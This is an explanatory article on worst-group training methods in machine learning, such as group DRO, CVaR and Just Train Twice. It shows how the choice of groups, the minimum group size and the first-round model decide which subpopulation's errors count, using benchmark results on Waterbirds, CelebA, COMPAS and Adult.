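# Who decides the groups when training optimizes for the worst-off subpopulation

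## Why training for the worst-off group requires a choice of groups

Worst-group training is a family of machine learning methods that fit a model to have low error on the group it serves worst, not only on average. A group here is any subset of people, examples, prompts or tasks whose average error a developer computes separately, such as speakers with a certain accent or photographs of one kind of bird. Researchers developed these methods because a model can score well overall and still do badly for some of its users. Unlike ordinary training, the methods need a way of dividing the data into groups, and the resulting model depends on that division. Sometimes a developer supplies group labels, but many methods infer the groups instead, which makes it harder to see who decided whose errors count.

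### How average loss neglects a small group

Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's output is on one example. Take n training examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y, and write θ for the adjustable numbers inside the model. Average-loss training, which textbooks call empirical risk minimization or ERM, looks for the θ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

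The average training loss gives every example the same weight. If the examples are sorted into groups that do not overlap (a partition), this average equals $\sum_g p_g L_g(\theta)$, where $p_g$ is group g's share of the data and $L_g(\theta)$ is its mean loss. A group that makes up 2 percent of the data therefore gets 2 percent of the weight. If the model must trade one group's errors against another's, lowering the mean loss of the other 98 percent by 0.01 reduces the average as much as lowering the small group's mean loss by 0.49.

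*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives speech recognition as the standard case, where overall accuracy is high but speakers with minority accents get systematically more errors. A toy problem in the paper isolates the cause. Users sit at either −1 or +1 on a line, the model must pick a single number for everybody, and each user's loss is the distance to that number. When one user in ten sits at +1, average-loss training picks roughly −1, the majority's own position. Picking 0 would protect the minority by being equally far from both groups, but it would raise the majority's loss. If everyone sits exactly on the two points, the average loss is 0.2 at −1 and 1.0 at 0.

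The neglect can also worsen with each retraining, since badly served users leave and the next model trains on data with fewer of them. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began equal in size, and the model was equally accurate on both. After 500 rounds of retraining to minimize average loss, the data contained almost nothing from one of them.

### Group DRO

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the average with the highest loss over a chosen set of reweightings of the data. A great deal hangs on the word "chosen". If the set is very broad, the model prepares for mixtures of data that nobody will ever meet. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, narrowed it by using labelled groups: the only reweightings they allowed were mixtures of those groups. The resulting method, group DRO, solves

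$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group g. The inner expression is the group's mean loss, and its maximum over groups is the worst-group loss. Each group's sum has its own $n_g$ underneath it, so the group's share of the data has dropped out of the objective. A group of fifty examples can set the direction of training as easily as a group of fifty thousand.

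An equivalent form shows how the training runs:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the maximum over q puts all the weight on the worst group, and the two formulas agree. In practice, training shifts the weight toward that group gradually. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) gives the update, and its own version adds random noise for privacy. All groups start with equal weight. At intervals, the procedure measures each group's loss, multiplies the group's weight by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where η is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Between these updates, it adjusts θ as usual, except that each example's influence is proportional to its group's weight.

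Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each, losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and a step size of 0.5. One update moves the weights to about 0.40 and 0.60, and a second, at unchanged losses, moves them to about 0.31 and 0.69. In actual training the losses do change, because the second group now counts for more. The weights stop shifting once the two losses are equal, though a large step size can prevent them from settling. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), a paper on medical scans, reports that on small datasets the weights can collapse onto a single hard group, and adds a term that pulls them back towards equality.

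### The test datasets

Three of the datasets researchers use to compare these methods come, in their usual form, from Sagawa and colleagues. Each contains a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but that nobody expects to predict it when the model is used.

Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95 percent of each kind appear on the matching background, so only 56 of the 4,795 examples show waterbirds on land. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrity faces, and the task is to recognize blond hair. Blond hair is more common among the women in these photographs, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 examples are blond men. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words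 like "never" are common in the contradictions, so the smallest group is the 1,521 pairs (of 206,175) in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation.

The following accuracies, in percent, come from Sagawa and colleagues' most thorough comparison, in which they tuned the settings of both methods on held-out data.

| Dataset | Average, average-loss training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, average-loss training | Worst group, group DRO |
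|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

These are large gains for a small loss in average accuracy, but the formula alone does not produce them. A large neural network can fit every training example, which brings every group's loss close to zero and leaves no worst group to upweight. With ordinary settings on CelebA, group DRO and average-loss training both reached 41.1 percent worst-group accuracy on new photographs. The gains appeared once the researchers kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalizing large parameter values or by stopping training early.

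Approximate labels also helped. In another CelebA run, the team withheld the gender label and instead supplied one for wearing lipstick, along with four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent with the right labels and 37.8 percent for average-loss training under a comparable penalty.

CivilComments is a dataset for detecting toxic comments on online articles. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark suite, marks which of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black, each comment mentions, so one comment can belong to several groups. Standard group DRO cannot handle this overlap. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, therefore trained it on four groups, based on whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any of the identities, and evaluated it on sixteen. During training,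 comments about Muslims were in the same group as comments about men with the same toxicity label.

The last two datasets describe people directly. Adult has 48,842 rows from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues pointed out in *Retiring Adult* (2021) that few women or Black people in the data earned that much, so "no" is nearly always right for them. A simple model is 92.7 percent accurate on women and 91.4 percent on Black people, compared with 85 percent overall. If sex defines the groups and accuracy defines the loss, men are the worst-served group.

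COMPAS is a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The dataset comes from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which followed defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years after they were scored in 2013 or 2014. Among those who did not reoffend, the score had put 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants in the higher-risk categories. Results on this dataset deserve some caution, because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing mistake that left too many reoffenders in the two-year files. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) also relays advice against using the data to demonstrate new methods.

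### Training on human preferences

Language models are also trained on human preferences. After a model has learned to continue text, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each person prefers. These records can be used to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. Fitting minimizes $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all comparisons, where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then learns to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model's probabilities on the same pairs without a separate reward model. In their standard forms, both methods average over comparisons, so if nine-tenths of the comparisons come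 from people with the same taste, the result mostly fits that taste. Group DRO can be applied to these methods with little change, provided that somebody can assign the comparisons to groups.

### Two purposes with the same mathematics

Researchers give two reasons for minimizing worst-group loss, robustness (the model should keep working when the data shift) and fairness (the model should not leave some people badly served). They often give both in the same paragraph. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), which concerns patients grouped by the combination of medical tests they had, observes that the shares of these groups may change as clinical practice changes. It adds that even with constant shares, a low average loss does not mean that the model performs well for every group. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic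 minimax problems* (2026) likewise lists disparities in healthcare next to language models that must cope with a change of topic.

The formula is the same for robustness and fairness, but q means something different in each case. For robustness, q is a guess about the future, and each setting of its weights is a mixture of groups that the model might encounter in use. If doctors were certain to keep ordering the same tests in the same proportions, the robustness reason would disappear, and average loss would be the right target. The fairness reason would remain, because it doesn't depend on a forecast. For fairness, q only serves to identify the group with the highest loss. Hashimoto and colleagues connect the fairness aim to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off group as well off as possible.

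Robustness and fairness also call for different groups. Waterbirds on land are a sensible group for robustness, but fairness does not apply to them. Blond men are the worst-served group in CelebA because few of the blond people in the dataset are men, and that rarity is not much of a social disadvantage. For fairness, each group's members need some claim to separate attention, which cannot be determined from the groups' losses.

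### The same users, grouped three ways

Even when the purpose is settled and the losses are known exactly, the choice of groups can decide which model wins. Imagine a service whose users fall into four equally large cells, and two candidate models with these mean losses:

| Cell | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, young | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Native speakers, old | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Non-native speakers, young | 0.20 | 0.35 |
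| Non-native speakers, old | 0.30 | 0.35 |

If we group users by language, native and non-native speakers both have a mean loss of 0.25 under model 1. Under model 2, the mean loss is 0.20 for native speakers and 0.35 for non-native speakers. Model 1 therefore has the lower worst-group loss, 0.25 compared with 0.35.

When the same users are grouped by age, model 1 has a loss of 0.15 on the young and 0.35 on the old, while model 2 has a loss of 0.275 on both. Model 2 is therefore better for the worst-off group. It is also better when each cell is its own group, with a worst-group loss of 0.35 against 0.40 for model 1. Model 1 is again better on average loss over all users, at 0.25 against 0.275.

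These comparisons use the same losses for every user and differ only in how users are grouped. Moving from model 1 to model 2 halves the loss of older native speakers and raises the loss of everyone else, including all non-native speakers. Developers will consider that change worse if they group users by language and better if they group them by age.

Always using the finest groups available still involves a choice of groups, because someone has to decide where to stop splitting. Splitting a group can never lower the worst-group loss, since the group's mean loss is an average over its parts and at least one part must have a loss as high as the whole group's. Finer groups therefore seem to set a more demanding and safer standard. But if splitting continues until every example is its own group, training concentrates on the single hardest example, which may simply have a wrong label, so the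 splitting has to stop earlier.

Experiments also show that the best groups for training need not be the groups one is worried about. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) altered four image and text datasets so that a misleading feature matched the label in 95 percent of one subgroup's examples and 80 percent of another's. Average-loss training then performed worse on one subgroup than on the other. Using those two subgroups as the training groups did not help. Averaged over group DRO and a simpler rebalancing method, accuracy on the worse-served subgroup was 69.4 percent, compared with 70.5 percent with no remedy. Grouping by the misleading feature together with the label raised it to 77.9 percent. The researchers knew which feature was misleading because they had introduced it, whereas a developer with real data usually does not know. Still,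 the result is evidence against the habit of finding a gap between two groups and then training with those same two groups.

### Where the choice enters

In group DRO, the choice of groups is easy to find because it is recorded in the column of group labels. Methods that don't use that column still depend on a choice made elsewhere in their design. Hashimoto and colleagues require only a minimum share of the data that a group must make up to be protected. Another approach first trains a reference model and treats the examples it gets wrong as the neglected group, so the outcome depends on how that model was built. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, use an adversary, a second model that searches for regions of high loss but can find only the groups its design lets it distinguish.

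Several methods that use no group labels in training still need them in the validation data, the held-out examples on which developers compare settings, so whoever labels those examples chooses the groups. In preference training, a developer who wants to sort people by taste must decide how many user types to allow. Where the groups are kinds of work, the list of tasks or the rule that sorts the prompts determines the groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts by difficulty, so it protects whichever band of problems is hardest for the model.

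## Setting a minimum group size and protecting every subset above it

Developers without group labels can still require low loss on every subset of the data above a certain size. They specify only the minimum group size α, as a share of the data. With α at 0.1, the method protects every subset that contains at least a tenth of the examples, such as women, people over sixty or people born on a Tuesday, including subsets nobody has thought of. Developers still influence which groups are protected when they set α and, less visibly, when they choose which variables may define a subset.

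### The mean loss of the worst share

The usual objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, where it gives the average loss of a portfolio in its worst outcomes. It is a form of DRO that can move weight onto any example, up to a cap. Writing $\ell_i$ for the loss on example i,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_q \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,\ell_i, \qquad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

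If αn is a whole number k, the cap is 1/k. The weighted sum is largest when each of the k highest losses gets weight 1/k, which uses up all the weight. CVaR is therefore the mean loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses.

It is also at least as high as the mean loss of any group that makes up α or more of the data, even if nobody knows who belongs to that group. To compute a group's mean loss, we give each of its $n_g$ members a weight of $1/n_g$ and everyone else zero. If $n_g$ is at least αn, those weights are within the cap, so the maximum already covers that weighting.

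Training usually relies on an equivalent formula that needs no sorting:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0) \Big\}.$$

A small increase in the threshold η raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount times the share of examples with losses above η, divided by α. The two effects cancel when exactly the worst α share of examples has losses above η, and the formula then gives the mean loss of those examples. For example, if the losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2 and α is 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 gives 0.5 + (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 1.0, the mean of the two highest losses. Examples with losses below the threshold don't affect the model at that step.

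### The chi-square version

Hashimoto and colleagues limit the weights in a different way. Let $w_i = nq_i$ be an example's weight relative to its ordinary weight of 1. Their method has no cap on single weights but restricts the average squared departure from 1, a quantity called the chi-square divergence:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w_i - 1)^2 \le \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\Big)^2.$$

A group with share α has $w_i = 1/\alpha$ inside it and 0 outside, and the left-hand side then works out at 1/α − 1. For any α up to one half, this is within the limit, so the worst case again covers the group. (When groups do not overlap, the smallest of them never exceeds one half.)

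The limit is larger than it needs to be, however. At α = 0.1 it is 81, but a group with a tenth of the data requires only 9. A limit of 81 includes every subset with at least 1/82 of the data, about 1.2 percent, so a developer who sets this method to protect groups of 10 percent is in effect asking it to protect much smaller ones too. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in general, worst-group loss is at most CVaR, which is at most the chi-square value.

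This objective also has a threshold form:

$$\min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + C\,\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max(\ell_i-\eta,0)^2\Big)^{1/2} \Big\}, \qquad C = \sqrt{1 + (1/\alpha - 1)^2}.$$

The constant follows Zhai and colleagues; the 2018 paper prints it with a stray factor of 2 before the squared term. Because the chi-square version squares the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold, an example's influence grows with that amount, whereas CVaR gives equal influence to every example above the threshold. In the earlier toy problem with one user in ten at +1, the chi-square version picks a point close to 0 instead of the majority's −1.

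Hashimoto and colleagues expect the bound to be tight when everyone in a group has the same loss. It is loosest when α is small and a group with a low mean loss contains a few members with very high losses. Training then concentrates on those few members, even though their group is doing well on average.

### Retraining after dissatisfied users leave

The same paper models what happens when a service keeps retraining on the users it has left. If $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group k in round t, then

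$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k^{(t)}\big) + b_k,$$

where $R_k^{(t)}$ is the group's mean loss, ν is the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The fraction ν falls as loss rises.

Under average-loss training, even perfect equality can be unstable. Suppose two equally large groups sit at −1 and +1, loss is squared distance, and a fraction $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of users stays. The mean, 0, serves both groups equally. But if one group gains a few extra users by chance, the mean moves towards it, more users leave the other group, and the mean moves further. Hashimoto and colleagues show that in this case any disturbance eventually leaves the groups unequal. They prove that with the chi-square objective, no group's share falls below α as long as every group's loss stays under a limit set by the retention and arrival rates, though they acknowledge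 that this condition is hard to verify in practice. In their two-group simulation, accuracy on the minority fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs of average-loss training, but stayed at about 80 percent with the chi-square method.

They also ran an experiment with people, using ten simple autocomplete systems built from 366,361 tweets that earlier research had sorted into African-American English and Standard-American English by estimated demographics. Five systems used average-loss training and five used the chi-square method, with African-American English making up between 10 and 90 percent of the data. A thousand workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with the help of one system, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction was 4.0 under the chi-square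 method and 3.7 under average-loss training, and retention was 85 percent rather than 70. Both measures fell slightly for the other dialect.

The ratings came from real workers, but the researchers simulated the departures in later rounds by feeding the survey answers into the equation above. They also assigned each worker a dialect, regardless of how that worker normally wrote. The workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference the training loss did not capture. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the method can help a minority it has no labels for, but provides little evidence about how real users would come and go. The researchers call the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the minority it implicitly protects may differ from the groups that have suffered historical bias.

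### How α decides between two models

Recall the service with four equally large cells of users, where the better of two models depended on whether we grouped people by language or by age. Without any groups, α takes over that role. If everyone within a cell has the same loss, the two models have these values of CVaR:

| α | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
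| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.275 |

With the same users and losses, model 2 does better for every α below 0.5, the two models tie from 0.5 to 0.75, and model 1 does better above 0.75.

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) use CVaR to test finished models and suggest two ways to choose the minimum group size. One is to use the size of a group that matters. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they group patients aged 50 or over by race and take the share of the smallest group, 5 percent. The resulting guarantee also covers all other subsets of that size, but the size comes from a group that somebody named.

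The alternative is to fix the highest acceptable loss and report the smallest α at which CVaR stays within it. Someone must then choose the loss limit instead of α. If a loss of 0.35 is acceptable in the four-cell example, model 2 passes for subsets of any size and model 1 passes only for those with at least half the users. If the limit is 0.26, model 1 passes for subsets with more than about 94 percent of users, and model 2 fails even on the whole population.

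The calculation so far assumed that all users in a cell have the same loss. Suppose instead that the cell figures are error rates, so each user gets either a right answer (loss 0) or a wrong one (loss 1). The worst-off share α then consists entirely of users who got wrong answers, as long as there are enough of them. Model 1 is wrong for 25 percent of users and model 2 for 27.5 percent, so model 1 has the lower CVaR at every α above 0.25. At or below 0.25, both have a CVaR of 1. Model 2 never has the lower CVaR, because the calculation doesn't treat the older native speakers as a group.

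In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied sets of reweightings defined by chi-square and related divergences. They proved that when loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an error, the model with the lower average error also has the lower worst-case loss, unless that loss has already reached its maximum of 1. With the smoother losses used in training, they show that the worst-case objective still tends towards the classifier that is best for the original data, and is more sensitive to outliers. They attribute this to the losses used in classification and to a set of reweightings that is too wide, which they narrow by assuming some structure in how the data may shift.

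### Which variables may define a subset

One way to narrow the set of protected subsets is to define them only by the input features x, known as covariates, and not by outcomes. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) do this in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*. They replace each example's loss with the expected loss of everyone with the same features, then apply CVaR to those expectations. A person whose outcome was a fluke no longer counts as badly served if the model does well on similar people.

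In their toy problem, a straight line through the origin must predict y = |x|. Fifteen percent of the points lie to the left of zero and follow the rule exactly, while the other 85 percent lie to the right and have random noise added to y. Average-loss training picks a slope of 1, which suits the right side but gives the left a mean loss of 1, compared with 0.80 on the right. Ordinary CVaR mostly selects noisy points on the right as its worst share, though no line could predict their noise. The covariates-only version is not affected by the noise and finds a line that compromises between the two sides.

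Expected losses are rarely observable because most feature combinations occur only once. Duchi and colleagues can estimate them directly when several annotators label the same input. Otherwise, they assume that similar inputs have similar expected losses, so somebody has to define similarity. Their method also lets the developer restrict the relevant features further, for example to geographic location for an image classifier trained mostly on Western pictures.

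Li and colleagues leave this choice openly to the analyst, who selects the attributes Z. Their procedure fits a model that predicts loss from Z, then computes CVaR on the predictions for separate data, with a correction for errors in the fitted model. Z can be anything from a single variable to every feature together with the outcome. In the warfarin data, errors vary much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone, so an analyst who includes only one of them will miss some badly served patients.

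In the four-cell example, Z matters at least as much as α. If Z is language, model 1 wins at every α. If Z is age, model 2 wins when α is below 0.8 and model 1 wins when it is above. The choice between language and age can still change which model wins, even though nobody has listed the groups.

Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, argue that the protected subsets should be defined by outcomes as well as inputs. A sufficiently flexible model can give each input its own best prediction, so improving the prediction for one input doesn't worsen it for another. Protecting subsets defined only by inputs then leaves the best model unchanged. On this view, a covariates-only method helps mainly when the model is too simple, like the straight line in the toy problem.

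Duchi and colleagues concede that two groups can have the same recorded features but different outcomes, because something unrecorded differs between them. Their example is predicting reoffending from the type of crime, when income and location also matter and vary by race. They extend their method to allow for a limited amount of this hidden variation. Subsets defined partly by outcomes can capture these groups, but they can equally consist of people whose outcomes were due to bad luck or whose labels are wrong.

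### Mislabelled examples

Wrong labels produce high losses, so a method that concentrates on high losses also concentrates on mislabeled examples. Zhai and colleagues tested two such worst-case methods, CVaR and chi-square training, on 5,049 training examples from COMPAS, the criminal risk dataset. Both did worse than average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next. The researchers then trained a model on average loss and removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, doing this five times in all. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both worst-case methods became stable and accurate. When the researchers flipped 20 percent of the remaining labels at random, average-loss training did slightly worse, while the worst-case methods did much worse.

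The flipped labels are better evidence than the first result. Removing the hardest examples would also remove members of a minority that the model performs badly on, so the first result cannot show that the removed examples were errors.

As a remedy, *DORO* proposes discarding the highest-loss share ε of each training batch and applying CVaR or the chi-square objective to the rest. The figures below are percent accuracy on the worst predefined group, out of four in COMPAS and sixteen in each of the other datasets. For each method, the researchers chose the settings that did best on those groups.

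| Training method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR after discarding | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square after discarding | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Discarding helps in every case, though the gain over average-loss training on COMPAS is tiny. More troubling, the best α on CelebA with discarding was 0.25, about thirty times the smallest group's share of the data, which is about 0.8 percent. An α that high does not guarantee protection for a group that small, yet it gave the group better results than an α matched to its size. In a separate test, the best share to discard was 0.5 percent, more than half the size of the smallest group. The method cannot distinguish mislabelled photographs from correctly labelled ones of rare people, so choosing ε also means deciding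 whose errors to ignore. Hashimoto and colleagues raised this problem in 2018, noting that a cluster of corrupted examples can easily resemble a minority.

### When the only safe answer is a guess

Perfectly clean labels would not solve the problem, because some outcomes can't be predicted from the recorded features. Blind Pareto Fairness, the method of Martinez and colleagues, minimizes the loss of the worst subset of size α. Features and outcomes together may define this subset, so it can include examples whose outcomes the features don't predict. An opponent repeatedly shifts weight towards high-loss examples, and the model retrains on the new weights. Every example keeps a small minimum weight so that the model still does as well as it can for everyone outside the worst subset. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as the chi-square method on the worst subset and better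 on the rest of the population.

They also prove that there is a critical group size below which the best model ignores its input and gives every label the same probability. The result holds for two standard losses, cross-entropy and the Brier score. With two possible labels, the critical size is

$$\alpha^* = 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\min_y p(y \mid x)\big],$$

or twice the error rate of the best possible predictor. To see why, suppose that predictor is wrong 15 percent of the time. The opponent can collect all the exceptions and match each with an ordinary case that has the same features. In the resulting subset, which makes up 30 percent of the population, both labels are equally common at every value of the features. No model that sees only the features can beat a coin toss there, and a confident model does worse.

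On Adult, the census income dataset, Martinez and colleagues found a critical size of about 0.3. With α at 0.15, their method was 52.3 percent accurate on white people and 52.5 percent on Black people. With α at 0.45, it was 80.2 and 88.0 percent accurate. A developer who lowers α to protect smaller minorities can therefore get a model that is useless to everyone, including those minorities.

The worst subset was not an obviously disadvantaged group either. At α = 0.15, about 51 percent of the people in it earned more than $50,000, compared with 24 percent of the whole dataset. Black people made up 5.6 percent of the subset and 9.6 percent of the data. A method that looks for prediction errors mostly finds unusual cases, and in Adult those are the high earners.

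### Narrower sets since 2025

Recent methods try to exclude implausible worst cases, and some reintroduce group information. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) uses sensitive attributes to help discover latent groups, then applies DRO to improve performance for the vulnerable ones. The models that predict outcomes do not take those attributes as inputs.

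*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) requires full group labels, so its method can't help a developer who has none. Its ambiguity set is narrower than one that admits every large subset, but wider than that of group DRO, because it also allows the examples within each group to shift, and more so in smaller groups. This corrects for the fact that a handful of training examples may represent a labelled group poorly. On a version of CelebA in which the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore them in testing, the method's worst-group accuracy was 72.1 percent, compared with 59.8 percent for group DRO.

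For data without labels, *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends the idea of discarding a share ε and protecting the worst α of what remains. Its models predict how long patients survive, and the loss compares patients with one another, so it can't be split into a separate loss for each patient. The method improved worst-group performance on two medical benchmarks. For ordinary losses it reduces to the CVaR version of *DORO*, and developers must still set ε and α.

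*Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification* (Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRE, which differs most from the other methods. It converts the features into waves of different frequencies and, instead of reweighting the training examples, considers every distribution whose average wave values stay close to those in the data. Leaving out the high frequencies excludes worst cases that depend on fine, noisy detail. SPECTRE can also minimize the error rate directly, which avoids the smoother losses that make other methods sensitive to outliers.

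On employment and income data from 20 US states, SPECTRE had the highest average worst-group accuracy of the methods tested and varied least between states. Its overall accuracy was at most 1 to 4 percent below that of the most accurate method. On COMPAS, the method of Hashimoto and colleagues was 36.6 percent accurate on the worst-served racial group. SPECTRE reached between 53.9 and 59.0 percent, depending on tuning, but plain logistic regression reached 59.5 percent, and all these figures varied widely between data splits. Barrainkua and colleagues' explanation is that for most racial groups in COMPAS, even a model trained on that group alone predicts poorly, so shifting emphasis between groups can improve little.

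With SPECTRE, a developer sets the range of frequencies and the permitted distance from the data instead of α, choosing values that give, for example, the highest overall accuracy or the lowest error on the worst-predicted label. These settings still determine which worst cases count, but neither translates into a minimum size for a protected group.

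## Inferring groups from a first model's mistakes

A developer can train an ordinary model, then use its mistakes in place of group labels in a second round of training, because the examples it gets wrong often come from groups it serves badly. Researchers developed the best-known methods of this type in 2020 and 2021. The developer doesn't have to list any groups or set a minimum size for protected groups, but still has to build the first model, and a different first model makes different mistakes.

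### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Train a reference model on average loss for a limited number of passes through the data, T.
2. Collect the error set E, which contains every training example the reference model gets wrong.
3. Make λ copies of each example in E and keep one copy of every other example.
4. Train a new model on this enlarged dataset, again on average loss.

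The final model therefore minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \;+\; \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

With λ = 1, this is ordinary training. The first round is limited because a fully trained network would fit every example and leave E empty. A network stopped early has usually learned the easy regularities, such as water behind waterbirds, but still gets many of the exceptions wrong.

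Liu and colleagues chose 60 passes and λ = 100 for Waterbirds, and one pass and λ = 50 for CelebA, based on worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. Without those labels, JTT loses its advantage. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent. The group DRO figures for the first three datasets come from Sagawa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues ran everything else themselves, so the results for average-loss training differ from those in the earlier table.

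| Dataset | Average loss | CVaR | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 96.0 / 75.9 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 82.5 / 64.4 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 82.0 / 68.0 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 / 57.4 | 92.5 / 60.5 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

JTT closed about three-quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between average-loss training and group DRO, without a group label on any training example. But its average accuracy was a mean of 4.2 points lower than that of average-loss training across the four datasets. The drop was largest on CelebA, at 7.6 points, compared with 2.7 for group DRO.

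JTT and CVaR both concentrate on high-loss examples, but JTT selects them once, whereas CVaR selects them again at every step. On Waterbirds, CVaR's selection sometimes included as few as 20 percent of the waterbirds on land, the worst-performing group. Liu and colleagues tested whether this instability mattered by rebuilding JTT's error set during the second round of training. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6 percent when they rebuilt the set every 50 passes and 77.1 percent when they rebuilt it every 10. They did not determine why a fixed set works better.

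### Who is in the error set

JTT did not use the training data's group labels, but the researchers had them and could check which groups the error set contained. On Waterbirds, the set included 87.5 percent of the photographs of waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1 percent of the set. The training data has 56 such photographs, so the error set must have contained about 257 examples. With 100 copies of each, roughly 5 percent of the photographs made up 85 percent of the data in the second round of training.

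To see who the others were, Liu and colleagues calculated each group's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data. Multiplying the enrichment by the group's share of the training data gives the approximate make-up of the error set:

| Group | Percent of training data | Enrichment | Percent of error set | Test accuracy, average-loss training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
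| Waterbirds on land | 1.2 | 15.92 | 19 | 72.6 |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8 | 6.97 | 27 | 73.3 |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0 | 2.40 | 53 | 96.3 |
| Landbirds on land | 73.0 | 0.02 | 1 | 99.3 |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water. The background predicts the correct label for these birds, and an ordinary model classifies 96.3 percent of them correctly in testing. Liu and colleagues suggest that they are in the set because waterbirds are fairly rare overall, so a model with little training tends to predict "landbird". On CelebA, the enrichment was 10.44 for blond men and 5.42 for blond women. Blond women still made up about three-quarters of that error set because the data contain so many more of them.

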